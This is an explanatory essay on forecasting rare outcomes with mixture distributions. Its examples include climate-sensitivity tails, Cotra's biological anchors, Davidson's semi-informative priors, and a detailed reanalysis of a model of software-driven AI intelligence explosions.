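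The upper end of the range can matter as much as the shape of the distribution. If the range runs from 1 to 1,000 instead, the chance of exceeding 50 rises from 15% to 43% under the log-uniform and from 12.5% to 41% under the lognormal. Forecasters often choose the upper end because it is a round number, so it is worth asking them whether twice that number is also plausible.

A hard bound assigns zero probability to everything beyond it, and no later evidence can correct that, because updating a probability of zero always gives zero. Some hard bounds are justified. For example, a share can't exceed 100%. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty*, point out that climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) has a justified lower bound, because adding carbon dioxide won't cool the planet. They see no similar argument for an upper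 bound.

Where there is no such argument, the forecaster can keep the range and add a heavy-tailed component with a small weight. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, does this for a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. Picking follows a distribution supported by earlier robots' records with probability 1 − ε, and a heavy-tailed distribution that allows for extreme failures with probability ε. If ε is 1% and a draw from the heavy-tailed distribution has a 30% chance of being disastrous, this component adds 0.3 percentage points to the probability of disaster.

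### Where to cut off a tail

Even a forecaster who avoids hard bounds has to end the range somewhere. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some risks, the answer depends entirely on where it ends. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in about two centuries, when climate change may have made their descendants much poorer.

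An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people. With a common formula for utility and a risk aversion of 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, each halving of consumption makes the extra unit worth four times as much. If the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal curve, but people have to estimate the curve's spread from a limited number of observations, their forecast follows Student's t instead, as with the river. The tail of Student's t shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre.

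Suppose the chance of at least x halvings is 1/x¹⁰ when x is large, and multiply it by 4ˣ, the value of the extra unit. The product is 0.0001 at 10 halvings, 0.1 at 20, about 2,000 at 30 and over 100 million at 40. More observations would raise the exponent above 10, so the product would start growing after more halvings, but it would still grow without limit. The expected value of the extra unit is therefore infinite. If people knew the spread, the normal curve would shrink fast enough to keep the expected value finite. Weitzman proved that the result holds for a broad class of distributions with an unknown spread, and named it the "dismal theorem".

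After 30 halvings, consumption is a billionth of today's, and nobody could live on that. Weitzman set a floor below which people die, and tied it to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If the society values survival at 100 times yearly consumption per person, his formula puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption, and at 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The floor makes the answer finite, but the extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much at the 1% floor as it is today, and a million times as much at the 0.1% floor. Weitzman thought nobody knew enough to choose between such figures.

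The climate economist William Nordhaus disagreed that the tail normally dominates policy analysis in the way Weitzman feared. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem's conditions are limited and exclude many kinds of uncertainty. He suggested a useful test in a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). An analyst works out the best building code for an earthquake that comes once in 100 years, then for one that comes once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the code stops changing, the analyst can safely stop. If it keeps changing, there is no best policy and the tail dominates.

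Nordhaus thought that climate policy would pass this test. He also criticized the utility formula, because a society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. He argued that ice-core records put an upper bound on climate sensitivity. A line fitted to the carbon dioxide and temperature records gave 10.8°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, which overstates the effect because warming also releases carbon dioxide. He proposed cutting off the distribution at about 12°C, and cited a proof by Costello and colleagues that such a bound rules out the infinite result.

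He then looked at how often economies collapse, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of cases, but he judged the tail too thin for the theorem to apply unless risk aversion was at least 4. That threshold appears to be too high by one, because his formula uses the exponent of the density near zero, while his data give the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is larger by one. For the very worst collapses he estimated an exponent of 2.4, give or take 0.75, which is only slightly above Weitzman's value of 2 for risk aversion.

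Weitzman (2009) accepted in his reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, that the infinity is easy to remove, but objected that the large number replacing it depends on obscure details of how the analyst thinned the tail. A bound on temperature also doesn't bound the damage. Economists extrapolate damage from small amounts of warming, where almost any curve can fit, and those curves diverge enormously at high temperatures. He did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis, and said that economists should respect conclusions that survive many assumptions about the extremes.

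Weitzman seems to have the stronger argument about expected losses, at least where nobody can bound the damage. Probabilities are easier to handle because they can't exceed 1. Cutting off a tail that holds 0.05% of the weight can't change the probability of any event by more than 0.05 percentage points. Someone forecasting the chance of a catastrophe can therefore leave out the rest of the tail once its weight is far smaller than the forecast probability. But anyone who later uses the same distribution to calculate an expected loss has to reconsider the tail.

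### Where weights come from

Weights can come from the share of experts who hold each view. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked AI researchers in 2019 when machines would outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. They fitted a curve to each of 289 sets of answers. Averaging the researchers' probabilities year by year would give a mixture with 289 equally weighted components. Zhang and colleagues preferred the median of each of the curves' two parameters, citing evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. Both methods put the 50% point at about 2060, but the median method gave a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates. This difference matters for estimating the chance of an early arrival, which depends heavily on the outliers.

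The curves also had to reach 100% eventually, so respondents who thought that such machines might never exist could not say so. The question's wording mattered too, since researchers asked to give the year for a fixed probability had timelines 57% shorter than those asked to give the probability for a fixed year. Expert shares therefore partly reflect how the survey was designed, even before they are pooled into one number.

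A reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one at hand, gives weights based on frequency. If 3 of 60 comparable dams failed within ten years, 5% is a sensible starting weight for failure over the next ten years. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. The method is also limited in Perrier's warehouse, where the records of earlier robots determine the ordinary part of the distribution, but experts have to estimate ε until AI-specific failures accumulate.

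Forecasters who have a track record for their models can weight them by how well they predicted past results. In Bayesian model averaging, they multiply each model's weight by the probability it assigned to what actually happened, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If two models start with equal weights and one assigned 20% to the observed result while the other assigned 5%, the weights become 80% and 20%. After three such results they are 98.5% and 1.5%. The method assumes that one of the models is right, so with enough data it usually puts nearly all the weight on the best of them, even if all are wrong. Stacking, which drops that assumption, uses the weights that would have made the combined forecast perform best on data the models had not seen. It often gives weight to several models that make different mistakes.

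Both methods work only if the models give different predictions for something that has already happened. The record of human-led AI research may therefore be of little help in weighting the chip-limited model of AI progress against the self-improvement model.

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis*, propose a way to weight economic scenarios before any outcome is available. They take a trusted statistical forecast as a reference and choose the weights that make the mixture hardest to tell apart from it. Their measure is the expected error rate of someone who sees one draw and has to guess which of the two it came from, so a rate of 50% means the two are identical. This may suit ordinary economic forecasting, but it does little for rare outcomes because, as Adrian and colleagues acknowledge, the measure plays down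 differences in the tails. If a mixture copies the reference except for a 1% weight on a catastrophe far outside the reference's range, the error rate is still 49.75%, so a 1% chance of catastrophe scores almost the same as none.

The remaining option is to weight the models equally. *Addressing partial identification in climate modeling and policy analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) describes simple or weighted averaging as the usual emphasis when climate models disagree. Equal weights are easy to defend when nobody can say which model is better, but they depend on how the forecaster divides up the list of models. Splitting one model into two variants doubles its combined weight relative to each of the others.

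The result also depends on whether one averages the studies' distributions or their percentiles. Weitzman took 22 studies of climate sensitivity, averaged their 5% levels (the level each study gave a 5% chance of being exceeded), and got 7°C. An equal mixture of the studies would have a different 5% level. Suppose two studies both centre a quantity on 3, with normal curves whose standard deviations are 0.6 and 4. Their 5% levels are 4.0 and 9.6, which average to 6.8. The mixture's 5% level is 8.1, because nearly all the probability in its upper tail comes from the study with the wider curve. Nordhaus noticed another problem with averaging the levels. One of the 22 studies gave an infinite 5% level, and Weitzman had to replace it with 8.2°C to keep the average finite. In a mixture, that study could have added at most its weight, 1/22 or 4.5 percentage points, to the probability of exceeding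 any given temperature.

### Rival models or repeated measurements

Nordhaus's deeper objection to the averaging was that he saw the 22 studies as separate estimates of a single quantity, which should narrow the answer when combined. In his example, one group has 10 observations and another has 10,000. With a standard deviation of 1, the 95th percentile of the error in the estimated mean is 0.52 for the small group and 0.016 for the large one (his own figures are somewhat higher). Averaging the two percentiles gives 0.27, while pooling all the observations gives 0.016. He thought Weitzman's procedure would be right only if every study used exactly the same data. Weitzman replied that most climate scientists regard the studies as different models with different methods, so averaging them is loosely a case of Bayesian model averaging.

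This disagreement can greatly change the probability of a rare outcome. Suppose one method estimates that some future AI system needs 10²⁸ operations to train and another estimates 10³², and each estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. If only one method is sound, an equal mixture of the two gives a 25% chance that 10²⁸ operations are enough. If both are sound and their errors are independent, the standard rule weights each estimate by its precision, which gives a combined estimate of 10³⁰ with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The chance that 10²⁸ operations are enough is then 0.23%, about a hundredth of what the mixture gives.

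Two sound methods with independent errors, each with a stated accuracy of one order of magnitude, would seldom give estimates four orders of magnitude apart. A gap that wide suggests that at least one method is wrong, which favours the mixture. The case for combining the estimates would be much stronger if they had been 10³⁰ and 10³¹.

The opposite mistake is to treat one piece of evidence as several. Suppose a forecaster has three models, two of which are variants built on the same dataset. Equal weights give that dataset two-thirds of the weight. If she thinks the dataset is no more credible than the basis for the third model, she should give each half the weight and split the dataset's half between the two variants. If the variants make an outcome 0.1% likely and the third model makes it 10% likely, this change raises the forecast from 3.4% to 5.05%. To check for shared evidence, she can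 ask whether learning that one component is wrong should also lower her weight on another. If so, she should group the two and split a single weight between them. She also counts evidence twice if she sets a model's range from the last ten years of data and then gives the model more weight for fitting those same years.

### Biological anchors

The best-known mixture in AI forecasting comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report by Cotra (2020) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She first had to estimate how much computation the training would take, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Because nobody knew the amount, she used six comparisons with biology, which the research organisation Epoch AI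 has summarised.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, quick feedback during training | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with slower feedback | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with very slow feedback | 15% |
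| Genome | A model with about as much information as the human genome | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates are too low | 10% |

The "horizon" is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has improved it. Each hypothesis was a wide distribution over FLOP. Cotra mixed them, then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend. The resulting median date was 2052.

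The probability of early dates depends mostly on the hypotheses that require the least compute. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the median of the lifetime anchor as about 10²⁸ FLOP. At that amount of compute, the anchor contributes half its 5% weight, or 2.5 percentage points. The weight is low because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Someone more impressed by how little experience a child needs might have given the anchor 20%, and it would then contribute 10 points. The evolution anchor, at around 10⁴¹ FLOP, adds almost nothing to the probability of early dates, and mainly takes weight away from hypotheses that would. The 10% for "none of these" lowers the cumulative probability at every date, so the forecast reaches 50% only when the weighted average of the six anchors reaches 55.6%.

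Five of the six anchors, with 80% of the total weight, also depend on an estimate of the brain's processing power. If that estimate is ten times too high, all five shift together. The mixture captures this dependence only if all five use the same draw of the estimate.

The economist David Roodman raised the objection about repeated measurements in an April 2020 review, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. He mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach to its frameworks, which he contrasted with the Bayesian rule for combining two normal estimates of one parameter, where each is weighted by its precision. But the anchors are many orders of magnitude apart, and evolution and a human childhood can't both be the right guide to how much compute training requires. A mixture therefore seems the better choice here, although the three neural-network anchors are close to being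 variants of one idea. The Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but defends it as a way of bounding the date.

It is too early to score the 2052 forecast, but Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040 by August 2022. She did so partly because she had settled on a less demanding definition of "transformative".

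### Semi-informative priors

A year after Cotra's draft, also at Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should expect who knew only how long people had been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how much effort they had put in. He treated the attempt as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. The forecaster chooses p, the chance that the first trial would have succeeded. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

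1/(1/p + n),

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(1/p − 1 + n + m).

Suppose each calendar year since 1956, when the field got its name, is one trial. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed. The table gives the chance of AGI in the following 16 years for four values of p.

| Chance that the first trial succeeds | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Weight after 64 failures, from equal weights |
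|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 12.4% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 34% |

An equal mixture of the four values gives 6.8%. The failures are evidence against the optimistic values, so updating the weights to account for them lowers the result to 5.6%. The two most optimistic values still contribute more than two-thirds of that 5.6%.

Davidson used reference classes, such as other ambitious research goals in science and engineering, to choose plausible values of p. Epoch AI explains that he also mixed three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a fixed amount of research labour and a fixed amount of computation. The definition strongly affects the early tail because, when investment is growing fast, the next few years contain many more labour and computation trials than the same number of past years, which makes AGI more likely to arrive soon.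 His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other plausible inputs gave 1% to 18%. The shorter *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong summary, objected that there was never a clear-cut "first trial", so no probability could sensibly be attached to it. The framework also ignores partial progress, since a year in which AI systems improve enormously counts as the same failure as a year in which nothing happens. With annual trials and p at 1 in 300, five failures from 2021 to 2025 only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369. Davidson intended the estimate as a starting point, to which a forecaster would add knowledge of how AI works. An estimate of 8% by 2036 can't be scored yet, and a single outcome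 would be only weak evidence about whether 8% was right.

### Software

Forecasters don't need to program a simulation from scratch to use a mixture. On the forecasting site Metaculus, someone answering a question about a number or a date can add several bell-shaped components and set the centre, width and weight of each with sliders. Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, accepts a mixture as one line of text. Suppose cases of a disease will probably multiply by 1 to 3 next winter, but there is a 10% chance of a new strain that would multiply them by 2 to 100. The chance of more than a tenfold rise is

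```
rise = mixture([1 to 3, 2 to 100], [0.9, 0.1])
1 - cdf(rise, 10)
```

Squiggle interprets "1 to 3" as a lognormal distribution with that 90% interval, and "cdf" gives the probability of a value no higher than 10. The probability of a value above 10 is about 6.1%, compared with less than one in ten million for the familiar strain alone. Raising the new strain's weight from 10% to 20% doubles the 6.1%, while raising the top of the second range from 100 to 1,000 increases it to 7.9%.

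## A worked case: how fast AI progress becomes once AI does the research

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, forecasts how fast AI would improve once AI systems did all the research. Tom Davidson, who also wrote the report on semi-informative priors, made the forecast with Tom Houlden. One event they consider is ten years of AI progress, at recent rates, within a single year. This doesn't happen if every parameter takes its middle value, but their mixture gives it an 18% chance.

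### The feedback loop

The forecast starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. These systems work on software, which here means everything except extra computing power, including algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. Davidson and Houlden hold computing power fixed throughout, which they call a conservative assumption.

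The loop can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can now run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress accelerates.

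Progress holds a steady pace when each doubling of software takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Researchers describe the returns to software research with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware, so Davidson and Houlden also assume a ceiling and let r fall steadily to zero as software approaches it.

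Their simulation repeats four lines:

```
software      = 2 × software
time          = time + doubling time
doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))
r             = r − (starting r ÷ doublings to the ceiling)
```

The remaining symbol, p, measures how well research runs in parallel. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour suddenly doubles. With p at 0.3, doubling labour raises the pace by only 23%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same computers.

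### The four inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

The range for the initial speed-up rests largely on researchers' guesses. In one survey, five researchers estimated how much such AI would accelerate AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a fivefold overall speed-up means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, the result for software was 28 times. Two other methods gave 15 and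 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number, 8, as their middle value, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

They calculated p by multiplying 0.5, the share of software progress they credit to labour rather than computing power, by 0.6, a penalty for working in parallel.

### One run on the middle values

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up shortens this to 11.4 days. The algorithm then needs the number of doublings to the ceiling. A footnote in the paper converts years into doublings at four a year, which would put the middle ceiling 44 doublings away and can mislead anyone who tries to reproduce the result.

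At that rate, however, AI could never make ten years of progress in one. Software doubles four times a year and accounts for half of AI progress, so software alone would have to double eight times to match one year of total progress, and 80 times to match ten. At four doublings a year, even the most distant ceiling, 16 years, would be only 64 doublings away, so the published chance would have to be 0%.

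The footnote counts doublings of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The algorithm counts doublings of software, and Davidson and Houlden estimate elsewhere in the paper that one doubling of effective compute is worth about two of software. The middle ceiling is therefore 88 software doublings away, and a run on the middle values looks like this:

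| Software doublings so far | Time since the start | r | Next doubling takes | Years of AI progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 0 |
| 15 | 4.7 months | 1.00 | 8.6 days | 1.9 |
| 30 | 9.4 months | 0.79 | 12.3 days | 3.8 |
| 35 | 11.7 months | 0.72 | 17 days | 4.4 |

Progress accelerates for almost five months, until r has fallen to 1, and then slows down. The first year brings about 4.4 years of progress, and no later year brings more. If the ceiling were 44 doublings away, the first year would bring 3.2 years of progress. A forecaster who relied on this run would say that three years of progress in one year is certain and ten is impossible.

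### The mixture

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the four ranges, with these results:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The single-value forecast therefore gives too high a chance of three years of progress in one year, and too low a chance of ten. A rough recalculation over a grid of input values, assuming eight doublings per year, gives a 17% chance of ten years of progress in one, so the published figure does seem to be based on that rate.

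The log-uniform range for r gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1, whereas a single assumed value would make that chance either 0% or 100%. But starting just above 1 isn't enough to produce ten years of progress in one year, because r soon falls below 1 on the way to the ceiling. With r at its median of 1.2 and the other three inputs at the most favourable ends of their ranges, the best year brings about nine and a half years of progress. The entire 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year therefore comes from values of r above the median. In the recalculation, about 70% of that chance comes from values above 2.2, which have only a 22% probability.

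Fixing r at its middle value therefore reduces the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to zero. Fixing the distance to the ceiling at its middle value of 11 years leaves the chance at about a fifth. The ceiling still matters, because the event is impossible if the distance is less than ten years. Fixing the distance at 9.5 years instead would reduce the chance to zero.

### Where the value of 1.2 comes from

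Nobody has measured r for AI systems that do their own research. Davidson and Houlden started from a related measurement by Epoch AI, which compared growth in the number of computer vision researchers with growth in the training efficiency of vision systems. They then made five adjustments.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
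| Raised for improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Lowered because computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Lowered because researchers could no longer explore new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Lowered because the easiest improvements will be gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but most of the factors are guesses, and the result lies close to the threshold. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, which would have led to a final r of 1.02, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, which would have led to 1.50. In the earlier paper, Eth and Davidson thought that improvements after the main training might raise r "perhaps by up to 2x". Leaving out these improvements gives an r of 0.83, and doubling r to account for them gives 1.65.

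Against this background, a range from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2 is not obviously too wide. Suppose each of the five adjustments could independently be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction (one standard deviation), and the initial 1.4 has Epoch AI's 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. The 90% interval for r would then run from about 0.25 to 5.9. This wider interval hardly changes the forecast. The chance that r is above 1 stays near 58%, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises by only about two percentage points. A very high r makes the explosion faster, but software still can't improve beyond the ceiling.

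### The distance to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden estimated this distance in two parts. They estimated that the first AI systems able to take over research would learn 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficiently than humans. They then gave a range for each of seven ways in which AI learning could become more efficient than human learning, such as more data, better data, freedom from the physical constraints of a brain, and direct communication between copies. The low ends multiply to 4 orders of magnitude and the high ends to 14. They thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top to 10. Adding the two parts gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year.

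Combining the low ends with each other and the high ends with each other gives the right bounds but little information about how likely the values between them are. If the seven gains are independent and each is log-uniform over its range, their total centres on 9 orders of magnitude and has a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2. The reduced range of 4 to 10 centres on 7, so lowering the top also lowered the middle. Using the independent draws instead, with no allowance for double counting, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to nearly 30%.

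After publication, a reader argued that 14 was not so extreme for the limits of what any technology could achieve. The cost of transistors, for instance, had fallen by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson reran the model with the top of the second part raised from 10 to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points from about 15%, and the chance of fifteen years of progress within four months rose from practically zero to about 10%. The original bound had made fifteen years of progress very unlikely because that much progress would have taken software almost to the most distant ceiling in the range.

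Another critic raised a more basic objection to one of the seven gains, a factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm. The critic asked why the factor could not be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits scarcely constrain it, and worried that readers would mistake a formal simulation for evidence about how large the explosion would be. Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded. He had added it to cover improvements that nobody had listed, and he thought the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's, which would put more probability on dramatic explosions.

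Davidson still defended the simulation, because it makes the reasoning visible and lets others enter their own ranges. He also thought the guesses were somewhat informative. Ten orders of magnitude is far more than any efficiency gain documented in machine learning, which gives some reason to expect r to fall below 1 before software has improved that much. But the documented gains measure how much less computing power is now needed to reach an old level of performance. Davidson accepted that they are weaker evidence of how much better a system could become with the same computing power, which is what the ceiling concerns.

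The critic seems right about the 18%, and Davidson seems right that the exercise is useful. Changing one poorly supported bound changes the estimated chance of ten years of progress in one year by more than half its original value, so that estimate mostly reflects the chosen ranges. The estimated chance of three years of progress in one year is more robust, because software can improve that much long before it reaches any ceiling in the range.

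### Other estimates of r

Much of the other evidence comes from Epoch AI. The best data in its paper *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the gain in playing strength from every change and the number of tests they run. These data give an estimate for r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If chess were the right guide, there would be about a 13% chance that r is above 1. Starting the chain of adjustments from 0.83 instead of 1.4 would lower the final value from 1.2 to 0.71.

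The central estimates for four other fields were above 1: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and two kinds of general problem-solving software. For each field, the researchers had only an average growth rate over several years, effectively a single data point, and none of the four results was statistically significant. Epoch AI therefore gave the most weight to chess. Estimates for the whole American economy are far lower, about 0.25 to 0.32, so software seems to be an unusually productive field.

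All of these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, tried to separate the two for language models, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 on. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew by about 0.85 a year, computing power by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds in research and labour one-third, so research input grew by about 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or 0.96.

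That is the return when labour and computing power grow together. If AI supplies unlimited labour but computing power stays fixed, only labour grows, which is a third of the input, so r falls to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill conclude that this adjustment puts all their estimates below 1, including those for vision and reinforcement learning. Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same reason, from 4 to 3. They also made a second cut, which may overlap with the first, because the scale of hardware is fixed. In the table, the rest of their chain is unchanged, and r again ranges from a third to three times its middle value. The last column comes from the rough recalculation, except for the published 18%.

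| Allowance for fixed computing power | Middle r | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance of ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of Davidson and Houlden's cuts | 1.2 | 58% | 18% |
| A cut to one-third instead of both | 0.95 | 48% | about 11% |
| A cut to one-third instead of the first only | 0.53 | 21% | below 1% |

A forecaster who can't choose between these rows could treat them as three components. With equal weights, the chance of ten years of progress in one is about 10%. She should also consider a fourth possibility that Ho and Whitfill raise. If research strictly needs both labour and computing power, progress will eventually grow only as fast as computing power, and no value of r will produce an explosion. That component adds nothing to the probability, so giving it a weight of 20% would lower the 10% to 8%.

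The evidence could also be biased in the other direction. Company data leave out the academic research that companies borrow from. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would reduce the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. Most of these models also treat smarter AI researchers as equivalent to a larger number of them, but a smarter researcher may achieve things that no number of ordinary ones could.

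Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and they call for experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign computing budgets to its researchers and measure how much the smaller budgets reduce their output. Such an experiment could improve this forecast more than another historical estimate would. Suppose its result were four times as likely under the table's last row as under either of the others. The weight on that row would rise from a third to two-thirds, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year would fall from 10% to about 5%.

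### Whether growth can run away

Many models of this feedback loop predict that, if r stays above 1 and nothing intervenes, capability will become infinite at a definite date. Toby Ord, a co-author of the Fermi calculation, argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such growth, which he calls singular, is harder to achieve than these models suggest. The models' equations assume that every improvement feeds back instantly. In practice, AI improves in steps, and each trip round the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time.

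With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of steps fit into any period, so capability is finite at every date, however large the steps become. Singular growth requires infinitely many steps before some date, so the generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but growth isn't singular because their sum grows without limit. Generation times of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on add up to 4 years, and even a fixed improvement at each step is then enough to produce singular growth.

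Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, because training and experiments take time. If there is a minimum generation time, he expects growth to accelerate while the generation time is falling, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Eth and Davidson had suggested that training runs could keep getting shorter and eventually approach zero, if developers use part of each efficiency gain to speed up training. They and Ord mainly disagree about how short training runs can get.

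Davidson and Houlden rule out infinite growth by assuming a ceiling, so Ord's argument applies mostly to their fastest runs. With r at 3 and the other inputs at their middle values, software doubles about once an hour at its peak. They also tested a version in which training has to speed up in step with progress, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year stayed about the same, at 19%. But that version sets no minimum training time.

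A minimum time per doubling or per generation would affect some outcomes much more than others. If no doubling could take less than two days, 80 doublings would take at least 160 days. That would rule out ten years of progress in four months, which the published mixture gives a 12% chance, but not ten years of progress in one year. If each generation took at least a month, a year would allow at most twelve, and they would have to average ten months of progress each to reach ten years. Someone persuaded by Ord should therefore move weight away from explosions that take weeks and make a smaller cut to the 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly needs to change.

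Ord also warns against reading too much into estimates of r, because whether growth is singular depends on returns at every future level of capability, and researchers can only measure returns at the levels reached so far. He counts a measured return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He also doesn't conclude that automated AI research would be safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

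### Measuring the loop

AI already does part of the work of AI research. Ord's examples include finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022 and writing code for new AI systems in 2026. For the second, he cites the system card (the safety and capability report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These examples show that the loop has begun, but they don't provide a value for any of the four inputs.

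The share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor measure of the speed-up. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and AI reduces that time to zero. The other 60% still takes as long as before, so the project runs 1.67 times as fast. A company could truthfully report that AI writes all its code while its research runs less than twice as fast as before.

Better measurements of the speed-up would also have only a small effect on the forecast chance of ten years of progress in one. In the rough recalculation, doubling both ends of the range for the initial speed-up, to 4 and 64, raises that chance from 17% to only about 20%, because how long the acceleration lasts still depends on r and the ceiling. A large speed-up before full automation also leaves less room for later growth, since it uses up easy improvements and brings the ceiling closer.

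Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this in a version where AI's contribution grows gradually over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one was 32%, higher than in the main version. They attribute the increase to the inputs. Because this simulation starts earlier, they gave it a higher r (0.57 to 5.1) and a more distant ceiling (9 to 19 years away). Davidson later said that leaving the inputs unchanged would have made the explosion slower.

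The most useful measurements would therefore be of r and the generation time. To measure r, companies would have to record how much their software improves for a given increase in research effort, while holding computing power fixed or at least accounting for its growth. For the generation time, Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report how long each round of training takes. If those times kept falling by a similar proportion with each generation, a forecaster would have reason to keep the fastest runs in the mixture. If the times stopped falling at a few months while AI took over more of the research, she should sharply cut the weight on the fastest runs.

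## Forecasting dates when the growth rate is uncertain

People often forecast when AI will reach some level of ability by extending a trend. They divide the remaining distance by the growth rate to estimate the date. Anyone unsure of the rate should also be unsure of the date, and if the target is distant, modest uncertainty about the rate can make the date uncertain by years.

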